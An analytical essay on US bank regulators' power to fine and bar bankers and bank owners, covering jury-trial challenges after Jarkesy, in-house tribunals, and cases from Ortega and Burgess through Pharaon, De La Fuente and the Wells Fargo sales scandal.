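Saul Ortega and David Rogers ran First National Bank in Edinburg, Texas, which lost $174 million on investments in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 2008 crisis. The OCC told the bank to raise capital. The bank lent money to friends, relatives and employees, who used it to buy stock in the bank's parent company. The parent then passed money back to the bank as new capital. In May 2009, for example, the bank lent Blanca Gonzalez $250,000, and three days later she bought $250,050 of stock. An expert for the OCC counted 63 such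 loans. The bankers were in frequent contact with the OCC about capital but never told it about the scheme. The bank failed in 2013, and the OCC barred both men and fined each of them $250,000.

Wiener held that their case fell within the public-rights exception because Congress had created the federal banking system. Congress chartered national banks from 1863 to provide a uniform currency and help finance the Civil War, and it left their supervision to the executive branch. He also distinguished the bank regulators from the SEC, which until 2010 had to sue in federal court for penalties like those it sought from Jarkesy. Congress had never let the bank regulators choose between a court and their own proceedings.

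This historical argument is strongest for a national bank like Ortega's. Grand Rivers and Calcutt's Northwestern had state charters, and states chartered hundreds of banks before 1837 without any federal system. The federal government's main basis for supervising such banks is deposit insurance, which began only in 1933. Scudder's approach avoids this problem because an unsafe practice is the same regulatory concept at either kind of bank.

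Wiener also conceded that the bankers' concealment looked somewhat like fraud, the claim for which *Jarkesy* required a jury, but he thought the history mattered more. A court that gave the history less weight could well decide differently, especially in a case about lying to examiners.

### Burgess: no way out in the middle of a case

Ortega and Bonan could raise the jury question in court only after the agency had issued its final order. Cornelius Burgess, the former chief executive of Herring Bank in Texas, tried to raise it earlier. The FDIC accused him of paying personal expenses with the bank's corporate cards, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fifth Circuit denies petition for rehearing en banc in FDIC enforcement lawsuit* (2026).

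The FDIC began investigating Burgess in 2010 and ordered his removal and prohibition in 2017. The Fifth Circuit suspended that order because of doubts about the administrative law judge's appointment and later sent the case back for a new hearing. In 2022 a second administrative law judge, Jennifer Whang, recommended the same ban and $200,000 fine. Before the FDIC's board acted on her recommendation, Burgess asked a federal district court to stop it from doing so. The court agreed, finding that he was likely to win on his claim that he had a right to a jury.

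In *Burgess v. Whang* (2025), Judge Wiener overturned the injunction on 25 August, two weeks before the same three-judge panel decided *Ortega*. He relied on section 1818(i)(1), under which "no court shall have jurisdiction to affect by injunction or otherwise" the issue or enforcement of an order, except where the statute provides for it. The exception for suspensions did not apply to Burgess, who wanted to stop a final order before the agency issued it.

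Burgess replied that Congress must speak especially clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. Wiener answered that this rule applies when a law keeps such claims out of every court. Burgess could still take his claims to the court of appeals after a final order. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that people facing SEC proceedings can bring some constitutional challenges in a district court before the proceedings end, but the securities law has no ban on injunctions like the one in section 1818(i)(1).

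Washington Legal Foundation (2025) objected that this rule improperly delays challenges to unconstitutional proceedings. That is a serious drawback, because even if in-house proceedings are unlawful, a banker must go through all of them before a court can say so. Without the rule, however, any well-funded banker could start a second lawsuit about the proceedings before the agency had decided whether he did anything wrong. The injunction against the FDIC in Burgess's case lasted nearly three years. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) refused to rehear the case, and none of its judges asked for a vote on rehearing by the full court.

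### The case for a jury, and the agencies' reply

The challengers' best argument starts with the fine. McGinley and colleagues, who support Calcutt's new challenge, point out that the penalties in section 1818(i) closely resemble those in *Jarkesy*. They come in three tiers, the amount depends partly on the banker's state of mind and record, and the money goes to the Treasury instead of to victims. These features suggest that the penalties are meant to punish, and in the eighteenth century common-law courts handled punishment.

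They also have a good answer to Wiener's history. Congress did not let bank regulators impose these fines until 1978. If Congress could avoid the Seventh Amendment by assigning a claim to an agency from the start, it could abolish the right to a jury for any new penalty.

The ban is harder to challenge, because an order that forbids future conduct looks more like a remedy from a court of equity. McGinley and colleagues avoid this difficulty by arguing that when a legal claim and an equitable claim share the same facts, a jury must decide the legal claim first, and its findings bind whoever decides the equitable claim. The FDIC used the same findings of misconduct for Calcutt's fine and his ban, so if a jury rejected those findings, the ban would fall too.

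This argument may help bankers less than it seems to, because it depends on the agency asking for a fine. If courts accepted it, the FDIC could drop the $105,000 fine it wanted from Bonan and seek only the ban, which matters far more to both sides. To stop that, challengers would have to show that a ban is itself a punishment that requires a jury. In 2000, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described prohibition orders as punitive in a case about a time limit.

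For a banker, a ban is usually a heavier penalty than a fine. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA, 2025) objected that Burgess could be "permanently banned from his chosen profession" by the agency that accused him. It would be strange if the Constitution guaranteed a banker a jury before the government fined him $105,000 but not before it ended his career.

Ortega and Rogers also argued that such a severe sanction should require "clear and convincing" evidence. Under the ordinary standard, the OCC had only to show that its allegations were more likely true than not. Wiener rejected the argument because the Supreme Court has accepted that standard even in proceedings that permanently bar someone from a profession.

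The agencies answer that a banker's job depends on a public program. McGinley and colleagues report that in Calcutt's case, the FDIC argued it was protecting an insurance system the federal government created and runs, and deterring misconduct that could cost public money. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported the OCC in *Ortega*, added that Congress and the executive have traditionally had exclusive control over national banks.

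This is a good reason for the government to decide who may run an insured bank, but it does not explain why the government must also decide whether Bonan knew that his employees could not repay a loan. A jury can decide that, though it might find complicated capital rules harder. *7th Circ. Judge Probes FDIC's In-House Enforcement Powers* (Bott, 2025) reports that a judge at the September 2025 hearing asked whether Bonan had waived his right to a jury by working at an insured bank. The final opinion did not rely on this idea, which could have taken away the right to a jury from people in many other regulated jobs.

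### The judges who hear the evidence

Bankers have also challenged how the administrative law judges were appointed and how hard they are to dismiss.

The complaint about how administrative law judges were appointed succeeded, but for Calcutt and Burgess it mostly led to a second hearing and more delay. Both rehearings followed from *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint such judges. Ortega and Rogers challenged Whang's appointment too, but the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim in one paragraph, because the Treasury Secretary had appointed her.

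Bonan's complaint about the judges' job protection is still unresolved. An agency can dismiss these judges only for good cause, and the officials who decide whether there is good cause have similar protection. The FDIC's board members serve fixed terms. Bonan argued that this unlawfully limits the President's control over the executive branch, and the FDIC did not defend the protections. But without them, a President could pressure the people who decide a banker's case, or one day the case of an AI company's owner.

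The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the protections are lawful, because Bonan had not shown that they harmed him. The Supreme Court had held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that an official with unlawful job protection still has authority to act, so a person who wants an order overturned must show that the protection harmed them. One of the Court's examples was a President who says publicly that he would dismiss the official if the law allowed it, but Bonan could say only that a President might have dismissed someone.

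Few bankers will meet this test, because Presidents rarely take an interest in the judge hearing a case about a small bank. A challenge before the final order might avoid the problem, since Scudder noted that the Fifth Circuit has limited the *Collins* rule to people who want to undo an order an agency has already issued. But *Burgess* prevents bankers from suing before that point. Even if the protections are unconstitutional, a banker in the Fifth Circuit has almost no chance of benefiting.

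### Prosecutor and judge in one agency

Bonan's objection that the FDIC was both accuser and judge also failed. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency may investigate a case and then decide it, and courts presume that its officials are honest unless there is specific evidence of bias. Bonan pointed to rulings against him, which are not enough to show bias. He also complained that he could not question witnesses under oath before the hearing. The Seventh Circuit replied that he had cross-examined those who testified and had taken depositions from several who could not attend.

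*Ortega* is a more troubling example of the arrangement. After a twelve-day hearing, Whang recommended against banning the two men. She found credible testimony that they had acted out of good-faith concern for the bank and its depositors in a crisis. The Comptroller, who heads the agency that brought the charges, overruled her and banned them. His reasons were strong, since Whang had also found that they used deceptive practices and raised "sham capital". The Fifth Circuit asked only whether the evidence supported his decision and whether he had explained it well enough. A jury verdict in the bankers' favor would have been much harder to set aside.

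The bankers also argued that the OCC had acted too late, because it filed charges in September 2017 over loans that began in 2009. A general federal statute sets a five-year limit for such cases, separate from the six-year limit for pursuing someone who has left a bank. Wiener held that the five years begin when the agency determines that the conduct has harmed the bank or probably will. The OCC had not determined this earlier, partly because the bankers had hidden their conduct. The rule keeps bankers from avoiding charges by hiding misconduct, but it leaves them unsure when they can no longer be charged.

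### Cases still open

Ortega and Rogers have asked the Fifth Circuit to rehear their case, and in July 2026 McGinley and colleagues described that request as pending. Jeffrey Moats, who ran a small credit union for 25 years, has petitioned the Supreme Court through his lawyers, Dynar and Davenport. According to NCLA, the Fifth Circuit had left him to face the in-house tribunal of the National Credit Union Administration, and the agency sought $4 million in restitution and at least $1 million in penalties. Bonan's ordinary deadline to petition the Supreme Court is 10 November 2026.

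Calcutt may have the best chance of changing the law. The Sixth Circuit, which will decide his new challenge, described the public-rights exception as narrow in a 2025 labor case, *NLRB v. Starbucks*. If the court rules that he should have had a jury, the appeals courts will disagree about the same statute, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.

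## Ghaith Pharaon and Roque De La Fuente: barring the people who own a bank

A ban would end Calcutt's career in banking, but someone who owns most of a bank could otherwise leave every post and still use his shares to choose the directors. In 1950 the Federal Reserve Board left the directors of Walter Cosgriff's bank in office partly for this reason. Section 8(e) now stops a barred owner from electing directors, but it does not expressly require him to sell his shares.

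### What a barred owner can no longer do

Section 1818(e)(6), as printed in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, forbids a barred person to take part in a bank's affairs, vote proxies or vote for directors. It also forbids them to transfer a proxy, violate a voting agreement the regulator has approved, or "serve or act as an institution-affiliated party".

For a majority owner, the ban on voting for directors matters most. If he holds 60 percent of the stock, the holders of the other 40 percent choose the board. Without the rule on proxies, which are authorizations to vote someone else's shares, he could collect votes from friends or give his own to someone who would follow his wishes.

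The text refers only to votes "for a director", which leaves some doubt about other votes, such as one on a merger. The general ban on taking part in the bank's affairs probably covers them.

Section 1818(e)(7), which makes the ban industry-wide, applies only to individuals unless the agency specifically finds that it should apply to a company. An order against a man who holds his shares through a family company therefore does not automatically bar the company, although he would probably violate the order by telling it how to vote the shares. Neither paragraph takes away his dividends or any profit on the shares.

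### Pharaon and the hidden owner of Independence Bank

By 1985 the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in nearly seventy countries and was hiding losses far larger than its capital. Luxembourg, its nominal home, no longer wanted to supervise it. BCCI's managers hoped to make the United States its new home by buying an American bank, but they knew an open application would expose the losses. In its final decision in the case, the Federal Reserve (1997) found that they instead used a front, Ghaith Pharaon, a Saudi businessman and major BCCI shareholder who had declared a net worth of nearly $500 million.

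On 17 May 1985 Pharaon and BCCI's second-in-command, Swaleh Naqvi, signed an agreement to buy Independence Bank in Encino, California. Pharaon would be the registered owner of all the shares, but he would hold 85 percent of them for a company that BCCI controlled, which could buy them from him at cost. BCCI financed the purchase with loans that it could recover only from the shares, so Pharaon risked little of his own money.

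Pharaon then told the FDIC and California's banking department that he was the sole owner. BCCI approved four of the bank's five directors and put its own people into senior management, but in its annual reports to the Federal Reserve it denied having any interest in an American bank. BCCI collapsed in July 1991, and Independence Bank failed six months later. Vetting the buyer had not helped because the regulators had vetted Pharaon rather than BCCI.

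In September 1991 the Federal Reserve charged Pharaon with helping BCCI acquire control of a bank without approval and file false reports. He replied that the agreement was only an option to buy, that nobody had carried it out, and that an illegal agreement could not have given BCCI control. The last argument would mean that a secret takeover could never count as acquiring control. The Board rejected all three arguments, relying on the money BCCI had supplied and the directors it had chosen.

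Pharaon also said that he had not known what BCCI's annual reports contained. This did not matter for the fine, because even unknowing participation in a violation was enough. The ban required culpability, and his false statements to regulators were strong evidence of dishonesty. The Board found that he had shown both dishonesty and willful and continuing disregard for the bank's safety. It also found that his misconduct had caused the bank a loss and could have harmed its depositors. The administrative law judge had found that Pharaon gained nothing material from the Independence transactions themselves, but the harm was enough to meet the effects test.

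It barred him for life and fined him $37 million. Its enforcement lawyers had asked for the maximum, about $111.6 million.

Pharaon fought the case from Saudi Arabia. Grand juries in Washington, Miami and New York had indicted him, and he did not return to face the charges. The administrative law judge first recommended ruling against him without a hearing because he was a fugitive. The Board rejected that recommendation in 1994 (Tatel, 1998, *Pharaon v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*). It reasoned that a hearing did not require his presence and that it could collect any fine from his frozen assets. His lawyers then defended him at a nineteen-day hearing.

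The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the fine and the ban in February 1998. Tatel wrote that substantial evidence supported the Board's findings and that Pharaon's objections to its legal conclusions and choice of sanctions lacked merit. The judges later deleted two sentences from the opinion, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Pharaon, Ghaith R. v. FRS* (1998). One had justified the size of the fine partly by the amount BCCI invested in Independence. The other had counted BCCI's lost investment as a loss for the effects test, even though BCCI was behind the scheme. The Board itself had relied on harm to Independence Bank and its depositors.

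### Controlling shareholders and the exception for holding companies

The FDIC supervised Independence because it was a state-chartered bank outside the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve instead reached Pharaon through BCCI, which had become a bank holding company (a company that controls a bank) by secretly taking control of Independence. That brought BCCI's institution-affiliated parties within the Federal Reserve's removal power under section 1818(b)(3). The definition of such parties includes agents, and the Board found that Pharaon had acted as BCCI's undisclosed agent, so it did not have to show that he controlled BCCI. The appeals court left this approach in place when it upheld the ban.

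The definition of an institution-affiliated party covers a "controlling stockholder (other than a bank holding company)" but gives no percentage. The closest measure is the test in the Bank Holding Company Act, under which a company has control if it owns or can vote 25 percent of any class of a bank's voting shares, or if it controls the election of most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after notice and a hearing, that a company with a smaller stake has a controlling influence over management or policy.

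A bank holding company would usually be a controlling stockholder under any sensible definition. The most likely reason for the exception for these companies is that Congress wanted one regulator to deal with parent companies. Without it, the OCC could proceed against a national bank's parent as a person connected with that bank, even though the Federal Reserve supervises the parent. Congress divided the work the same way for cease-and-desist orders, which only the Federal Reserve can issue against a bank holding company. The wording in Calcutt's papers at the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) also excludes savings and loan holding companies.

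The exception does not protect the people behind the company, since the regulator can act against them under section 1818(b)(3). The Federal Reserve (1998) used this section against Robert Altman, a lawyer who was a director of the First American banks' holding companies and had also acted for BCCI.

James Leuthe of Pennsylvania is a plainer example of an owner behind a holding company. With his family and related businesses, he controlled 63 percent of First Lehigh Corporation, which owned all of First Lehigh Bank. The next largest shareholder had 6.25 percent. According to the FDIC's *In the Matter of James L. Leuthe* (1998), examiners criticized the bank's lending every year from 1987 to 1992, by which time it had almost no capital left. Leuthe, who was also chairman, said he had no role in lending decisions or daily operations. The FDIC rejected this defense because its orders had clearly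 stated his duties and he had taken an unlawful loan himself. It barred him and fined him $250,000. Its finding of culpability rested on willful and continuing disregard, not dishonesty.

### De La Fuente and the loans to his own businesses

Roque De La Fuente got into banking in the mid-1980s, when First International Bank in Chula Vista, California, was in trouble and recruited him to put in capital, according to the San Diego Reader's *banned banking*. The FDIC approved the deal, and his family eventually held about 60 percent of the stock. He joined the board in 1987.

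Between 1990 and 1995 the bank made twelve loans, worth about $10 million in total, to De La Fuente and entities connected with him. Some went to companies that his mother, a housewife in Mexico City, owned through offshore corporations. Jose Luis Andreu, a close associate of De La Fuente, acted for those companies. The FDIC charged De La Fuente in June 1997 and ordered his removal and a lifetime ban in November 2000. Wardlaw (2003) wrote the opinion on that order, *Roque De La Fuente II v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

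The main dispute was whether De La Fuente controlled the borrowers. Regulation O, a Federal Reserve rule, limits a bank's loans to its insiders and to companies they control. It presumes control in some cases where a person holds more than 10 percent of a company, and De La Fuente argued that anyone below that threshold did not have control. The judges disagreed because the rule also covers anyone with the power to exercise a controlling influence. The FDIC pointed out that an owner could otherwise escape the limits by having relatives hold the shares.

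Fine Particle Technology shows how far ownership on paper can differ from control. De La Fuente held only 5.6 percent of the company, which he moved into trusts for his children in 1995. But Andreu held 24.42 percent, bought with money from another company that De La Fuente partly owned, and a second associate held 5.02 percent. Fine Particle had no employees, and it passed $600,000 from one of its bank loans to De La Fuente, who used it to pay down an unrelated debt. The judges accepted the FDIC's conclusion that he owned, controlled or could vote at least 25 percent of Fine Particle's shares.

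The FDIC also relied on two other transactions. In June 1994 the directors considered giving up the bank's claim on 320 acres that secured a $1.6 million loan to a company belonging to De La Fuente's mother, in exchange for a claim on other land. They did not understand the proposal, so they called De La Fuente in to explain it. He answered their questions but did not tell them that the borrower was behind on the loan, or that developers valued the land because they could preserve it as wildlife habitat to offset damage elsewhere. After the directors agreed, he sold the land for $2.1 million. The borrower defaulted, and the bank lost more than $700,000 on the inferior land it had accepted.

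The other transaction involved a parking lot that the bank had sold to its tenant with a $560,000 loan. The buyer complained of fraud and wanted to cancel the purchase. De La Fuente falsely reported that he had settled the dispute, and the bank's president repeated this to examiners. The examiners gave the loan a milder rating than it deserved, so the directors did not have to put substantial new capital into the bank. In 1995 De La Fuente arranged for an employee of his companies to take over the loan, although he and the bank knew the man could not afford it. Bonan's loan to his own employees twenty years later was very similar.

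### What the Ninth Circuit upheld and what it rejected

| FDIC finding | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve loans broke Regulation O | Upheld, except that one loan was too old to count | De La Fuente was the borrower or controlled the borrower |
| Ten of the loans also broke Section 23A, a law on a bank's dealings with affiliated companies | Mostly rejected | The FDIC found a controlling influence without the required notice and hearing |
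| The land exchange met the misconduct, effects and culpability tests | Upheld | He hid important facts from the directors and gained while the bank lost |
| The parking-lot deal was an unsafe or unsound practice | Upheld | He misled examiners, and the bank knowingly accepted an unqualified borrower |
| The parking-lot deal breached his fiduciary duty | Rejected | He hid nothing from the bank's directors |
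| He benefited from the parking-lot deal | Upheld | He avoided having to put more capital into the bank |
| He acted dishonestly in the parking-lot deal | Upheld | He concealed the dispute from examiners |

The ruling is not entirely consistent on Section 23A. Wardlaw rejected the findings that rested on controlling influence, but later in the opinion she wrote that there was enough evidence of Section 23A violations in the four loans to Fine Particle. When the case came back two years later, the court described the Section 23A findings simply as reversed.

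An owner who stands to gain from a decision must tell his fellow directors everything relevant, even if they do not ask, so his silence about the land was a breach of fiduciary duty. Misleading the examiners did not breach that duty, because a director owes it to the bank, not to them. It was still an unsafe practice, which was enough for the misconduct test.

The court held the FDIC to a looser causation standard than the Sixth Circuit later did in Calcutt's case. It asked only whether a banker could reasonably foresee that replacing good collateral with worse would increase the bank's risk. The court doubted that the parking-lot deal had cost the bank anything, since the original buyer had already fallen behind and was threatening to sue, but it found the effects test satisfied because De La Fuente had benefited personally.

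The judges also applied the five-year limit that Ortega later invoked, which ruled out the May 1990 loan to a family trust. Three other loans were just as old, but De La Fuente had not raised the time limit for them before the FDIC, so the judges let the agency decide whether to count them. They rejected his argument that the FDIC could not charge him over loans its own examiners had reviewed for years without reporting a violation.

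### Was a lifetime ban too severe?

The FDIC had said the Regulation O violations alone would justify the ban, but the judges had rejected some of its findings and wanted it to reconsider. Wardlaw called the lifetime ban an "extraordinary sanction" but thought it "premature" to decide whether it was excessive. She was scathing about De La Fuente, who she said had used the bank as his "personal piggy bank".

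The FDIC reimposed the ban on 17 February 2004, according to its list of orders (FDIC, 2004). De La Fuente objected that some of the loans had made money, none had put the bank at risk, and he had gained very little. The FDIC answered that, regardless of his personal profit, ignoring the limits had given him and his companies a ready source of cash. The Ninth Circuit upheld the second order in *De La Fuente v. Federal Deposit Insurance* (2005).

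The FDIC's answer is persuasive when applied to an owner. The lending limits exist to stop him from treating depositors' money as his own, and even a loan he repays can violate them. The FDIC's other argument, that limiting the ban "in any manner" would reduce its deterrent effect, is weaker because it would be true in every case, including those where a shorter ban would protect the bank just as well.

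### Whether a barred owner must sell

The best textual argument for a forced sale is that a barred person may not "serve or act as an institution-affiliated party", and a controlling stockholder is one by definition. Perhaps, then, a barred owner violates the order just by keeping a controlling stake.

The better reading, though, is that a barred owner may keep his stock. "Serve or act" more naturally describes doing something than owning something. Congress would also have had little reason to forbid a barred owner to vote for directors if he could not keep his shares. And in a separate law, 12 USC 1829, Congress did forbid people with criminal convictions to "own or control" an insured bank. The new law on English football clubs, by contrast, lets a regulator force an owner out.

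De La Fuente's experience fits this reading. In early 2003, more than two years after the ban, he became involved in a proposal for First Community Bancorp to buy First International's loans, investments and deposits. The FDIC told him the ban forbade him to take part. He sued, claiming the agency was stopping him from selling his stock. The San Diego Reader reported that Judge Rudi Brewster rejected his constitutional claims and said the FDIC had clearly not blocked him from selling his shares, but let part of the lawsuit continue. A barred owner can therefore sell his own stock but may not help sell the bank's business. This distinction is hard to follow in practice because anyone who wants to buy the whole bank will want to talk to its largest shareholder.

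De La Fuente had also asked the FDIC to suspend the ban during his appeal. The agency refused (*In the Matter of Roque De La Fuente II*, 2003), partly because economic loss alone was not a good enough reason. An owner may thus have to leave his investment under other people's control for years before a court decides whether the ban was lawful.

Other powers can force a sale, but each covers only some owners. If someone acquires control without the required approval, the regulator can ask a court to order a sale under 12 USC 1817(j). If a bank's capital falls far enough, the regulator can make a parent company sell the bank under 12 USC 1831o. A cease-and-desist order can require a person to "dispose of any loan or asset involved" in a violation. That might cover shares bought through a front, as Pharaon's were, but it is harder to apply to an owner who bought his shares lawfully and later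 misused the bank.

Regulators can also use a settlement to take away an owner's votes. Pennsylvania tried to seize Leuthe's bank in December 1992 and then settled. He resigned as chairman and put his stock into a voting trust, so he still owned the shares but a trustee voted them. He also needed the FDIC's approval to become a director again. This was gentler than a forced sale, and it avoided a weakness of forbidding an owner to vote. Under such a ban, relatives and associates who hold much of the stock, as De La Fuente's did, may keep voting as the owner wants, and a regulator would have trouble proving it. The same problem could arise at an AI firm whose founder controls it through special voting shares.

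The orders against Pharaon, Leuthe and De La Fuente date from 1997 to 2004. No order against a majority owner since 2015 can be confirmed here, though one may well exist, because consent orders sometimes reveal little about the person they bar. Calcutt is the closest recent case, but he was a minority shareholder, and the FDIC barred him for what he did as chief executive.

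## Wells Fargo: the executives of a very large bank

Calcutt, Bonan and De La Fuente ran small banks and took part in the deals that led to their bans. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, thousands of branch employees broke the rules, and the OCC tried to hold executives many levels above them responsible. The OCC pursued eleven people and barred the former chief executive and the former head of retail banking by consent. It also barred a risk executive who had fought the charges, but lifted her ban in October 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

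### Fake accounts and sales goals

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches. Branch staff had sales goals and could lose their jobs for selling too little, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's group risk officer, acting Comptroller Michael Hsu described what employees did under this pressure.

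Employees opened accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for and moved customers' money between accounts without permission. They enrolled people in online banking without asking, falsified phone numbers and email addresses, and told customers that some products came only in a package. When a customer did want an account, employees sometimes delayed opening it until the next sales reporting period.

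The consulting firm PwC estimated that employees opened about 1.9 million unauthorized accounts between January 2013 and September 2016. More than a million of these involved unauthorized transfers of customers' money, and about 644,000 were credit card accounts. The estimate leaves out several of the practices, and lawyers for the executives have criticized how consultants and regulators arrived at such figures. The number of employees Wells Fargo dismissed for sales misconduct is more certain, at 5,300 over five years.

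Four independent directors investigated for the board. In April 2017 they reported that allegations and firings had risen as the sales goals rose, and they blamed the Community Bank's senior leaders. The directors had an interest in blaming managers, but the bank's former head of enterprise risk also testified that the root cause was pressure, starting with the incentive pay plan.

### What the bank and the OCC knew

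Several executives recognized the problem long before it became a national scandal. Hope Hardison and Patricia Callahan, who each served as chief administrative officer, testified that in 2013 they believed the misconduct was systemic. That November, the head of corporate investigations emailed Russ Anderson to ask whether they needed a monthly report "to tell us we have a systemic issue". Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, said he reached the same conclusion in the first half of 2015.

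It is less clear what the board knew. Russ Anderson argued that the directors knew of the misconduct by February 2014 but kept the sales goals until September 2016. Hsu did not decide whether this was true. The OCC alleged that Russ Anderson helped prepare a misleading memo for a board committee in May 2015 and persuaded colleagues to delete information about firings from it.

The OCC examined Wells Fargo in February and May 2015. The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank that May, following reports in the *Los Angeles Times*. Russ Anderson told *American Banker* that the OCC had paid little attention to sales misconduct before the lawsuit. She has an obvious reason to say so, but the OCC sent its supervisory letter warning that the bank's controls did not work only in June, after the lawsuit. On 8 September 2016, the bank agreed to pay about $186 million to the OCC, the city and the federal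 consumer protection agency.

### What happened to each executive

When the OCC announced its first actions against the bank's leadership in January 2020, all eight people it targeted had already left the bank. Bloomberg News' *Ex-Wells Fargo bosses face US$59M in fines; Stumpf gets ban* (2020) described the announcement as a sign that regulators were more willing to pursue individuals. The five cases below include both bans that remain in force.

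| Executive | Position | Main allegation | Penalty | Ban | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chairman and chief executive | Role in the sales misconduct | $17.5 million | Yes, by consent, January 2020 | Retired in October 2016 |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank | Significant responsibility for the misconduct | $17 million | Yes, by consent, March 2023 | Before the January 2020 charges |
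| Claudia Russ Anderson | Group risk officer, Community Bank | Poor controls, failure to warn superiors, misleading examiners | $10 million, later $0 | Ordered in January 2025, lifted that October | The bank fired her in February 2017 |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | Inadequate audits and failure to report the problem | $7 million, later $100,000 | No | Before the January 2020 charges |
| Paul McLinko | Executive audit director | Inadequate audits, failure to report the problem, lack of independence | $1.5 million, later $50,000 | No | Before the January 2020 charges |

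Stumpf settled at once. The OCC (2020) announced his consent order alongside its charges against the other four and James Strother, the former general counsel. Stumpf also promised to cooperate in related investigations, according to RegReport's *Wells Fargo former CEO fined $17.5 million, barred from bank, action shows* (2020). His $17.5 million fine was smaller than the pay he had already lost. BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo CEO banned and fined $17.5M* (2020) reported that he had forfeited about $41 million in unvested stock and that the bank had made him return about $28 million more in incentive pay.

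Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank for a decade, contested the OCC's case for three years before settling. The OCC initially sought $25 million from her but accepted $17 million and a ban, which it announced in March 2023 (OCC, 2023). She was the only former executive to face criminal charges over the scandal. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and her sentence included six months of home confinement. She was therefore convicted for her own act of hiding the problem from examiners, not for failing to control her staff.

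Other senior figures paid fines but kept the right to work in banking. Hardison paid $2.25 million and Loughlin $1.25 million. Strother paid $3.5 million under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2021), in a case where the agency had sought only a fine and a cease-and-desist order. The OCC (2025) collected $43.175 million from the eight people who settled before Hsu's decisions.

### Proving that a risk officer failed to act

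When a branch employee opens a credit card in a customer's name without her consent, the application may be nearly all the evidence a regulator needs. It records the act, the customer can confirm that she never asked for the card, and any false details on the form suggest dishonesty. Russ Anderson opened no such accounts, so to bar her for poor oversight, the OCC had to show what her job required, what she knew, and how much harm she could have prevented.

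The first part was fairly easy, because the statute's misconduct test can cover a failure to act. Her written performance objectives required her to challenge the business when it took too much risk, build strong controls and report problems upward. She agreed at the hearing that these were her duties. The FDIC had relied on similar evidence against James Leuthe, whose duties it had spelled out in its orders.

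Her knowledge was harder to prove. She received regular reports of misconduct and sat on a team that reviewed cases every week. In October 2015 she read a report by the consultancy Accenture, based on about 470 staff interviews, that identified ten high risks in the bank's sales practices. But she maintained that the problem was confined to "hotspots" where managers had unreasonable expectations. She testified that 3,477 firings for sales misconduct in three years "didn't concern" her.

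Russ Anderson has since defended this view by pointing out that 5,300 firings over five years come to less than one per branch per year. The arithmetic is right, but the bank fired only the people it caught. Executives had taken steps that reduced the number of employees whose misconduct the bank flagged, and Russ Anderson ran the team that did the monitoring, so a low count could mean that her controls were failing. Hsu rejected her account, but he often wrote that she "knew or should have known" about the scale of the problem. That wording does not fit well in a case about willful disregard, because a person cannot deliberately ignore something she merely should have noticed.

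The effects test raised the same difficulty as in Calcutt's case. Hsu found that the scandal had cost the bank more than $3 billion in fines and settlements. Russ Anderson argued that her failure to warn the directors had not caused this loss, because they knew about the misconduct and did nothing for more than two years, so another warning would have made no difference.

Hsu replied that the OCC had to connect only some of the loss to her, and did not have to calculate how much. He applied the stricter proximate-cause standard she wanted, and found that her failures had delayed the bank's response and foreseeably made the losses worse. He relied partly on Loughlin's testimony that the longer the bank took to deal with the problem, the more customers it might harm. He also held that other people's failures did not excuse hers.

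This answer is reasonable for the controls, which were part of her own job and did not depend on the directors, but less convincing for the warnings. Hsu inferred that the bank would have acted sooner if she had raised the alarm, but other executives had reached the same conclusion in 2013 and the sales goals survived until 2016. In a large bank, several people usually know about a serious problem, and each can say that the others would not have listened.

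The OCC could not rely on personal gain, as the FDIC had against De La Fuente. Its lawyers argued that Russ Anderson's misconduct had raised the value of her stock awards and let her keep her job. The administrative law judge, Christopher McNeil, agreed that she had benefited, but Hsu overruled him. The lawyers had not shown that the bank's illegal sales, rather than its ordinary ones, made it more profitable, and they had claimed elsewhere that the misconduct hurt the share price. It also seemed unlikely that she would have lost her job had she done it properly. An executive who ignores a problem will often gain only the salary she would have earned anyway.

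The strongest part of the case was her false statements to examiners. Hsu found that during the 2015 examinations she gave the OCC inaccurate information about the number of firings and denied that staff were under sales pressure. She also told examiners that "no one loses their job because they did not meet sales goals". These statements were an unsafe practice and a violation of federal criminal law, and they were the only basis for his finding of personal dishonesty.

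Hsu based the ban on more than the lies. He found that her weak controls, her failure to challenge the sales goals and her failure to warn superiors each counted as misconduct, and that together they showed willful and continuing disregard for the bank's safety. On his reading, the removal power already covers an executive who knows about a serious risk and does nothing effective about it. Some legal scholars want to make failed oversight a separate ground for removal, which would eliminate much of this burden of proof.

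### The auditors, and a ban the OCC had not requested

The OCC sought bans against only two of the five people it charged in January 2020, Tolstedt and Russ Anderson. It sought fines and orders about future conduct against the two auditors, Julian and McLinko. McNeil nevertheless recommended barring Julian. Hsu rejected that recommendation in the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on the auditors, because Julian had not had a chance to defend himself against a ban.

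Hsu did find that both men had acted recklessly. They knew sales misconduct was among the bank's highest risks, but from 2014 to 2016 they did not make sure the audit plan covered it adequately and did not report what they knew to the people who could act on it. Julian also left three of the bank's risk failures out of his recommendations on incentive pay for 2016. Hsu concluded that McLinko had grown too close to the business he was auditing.

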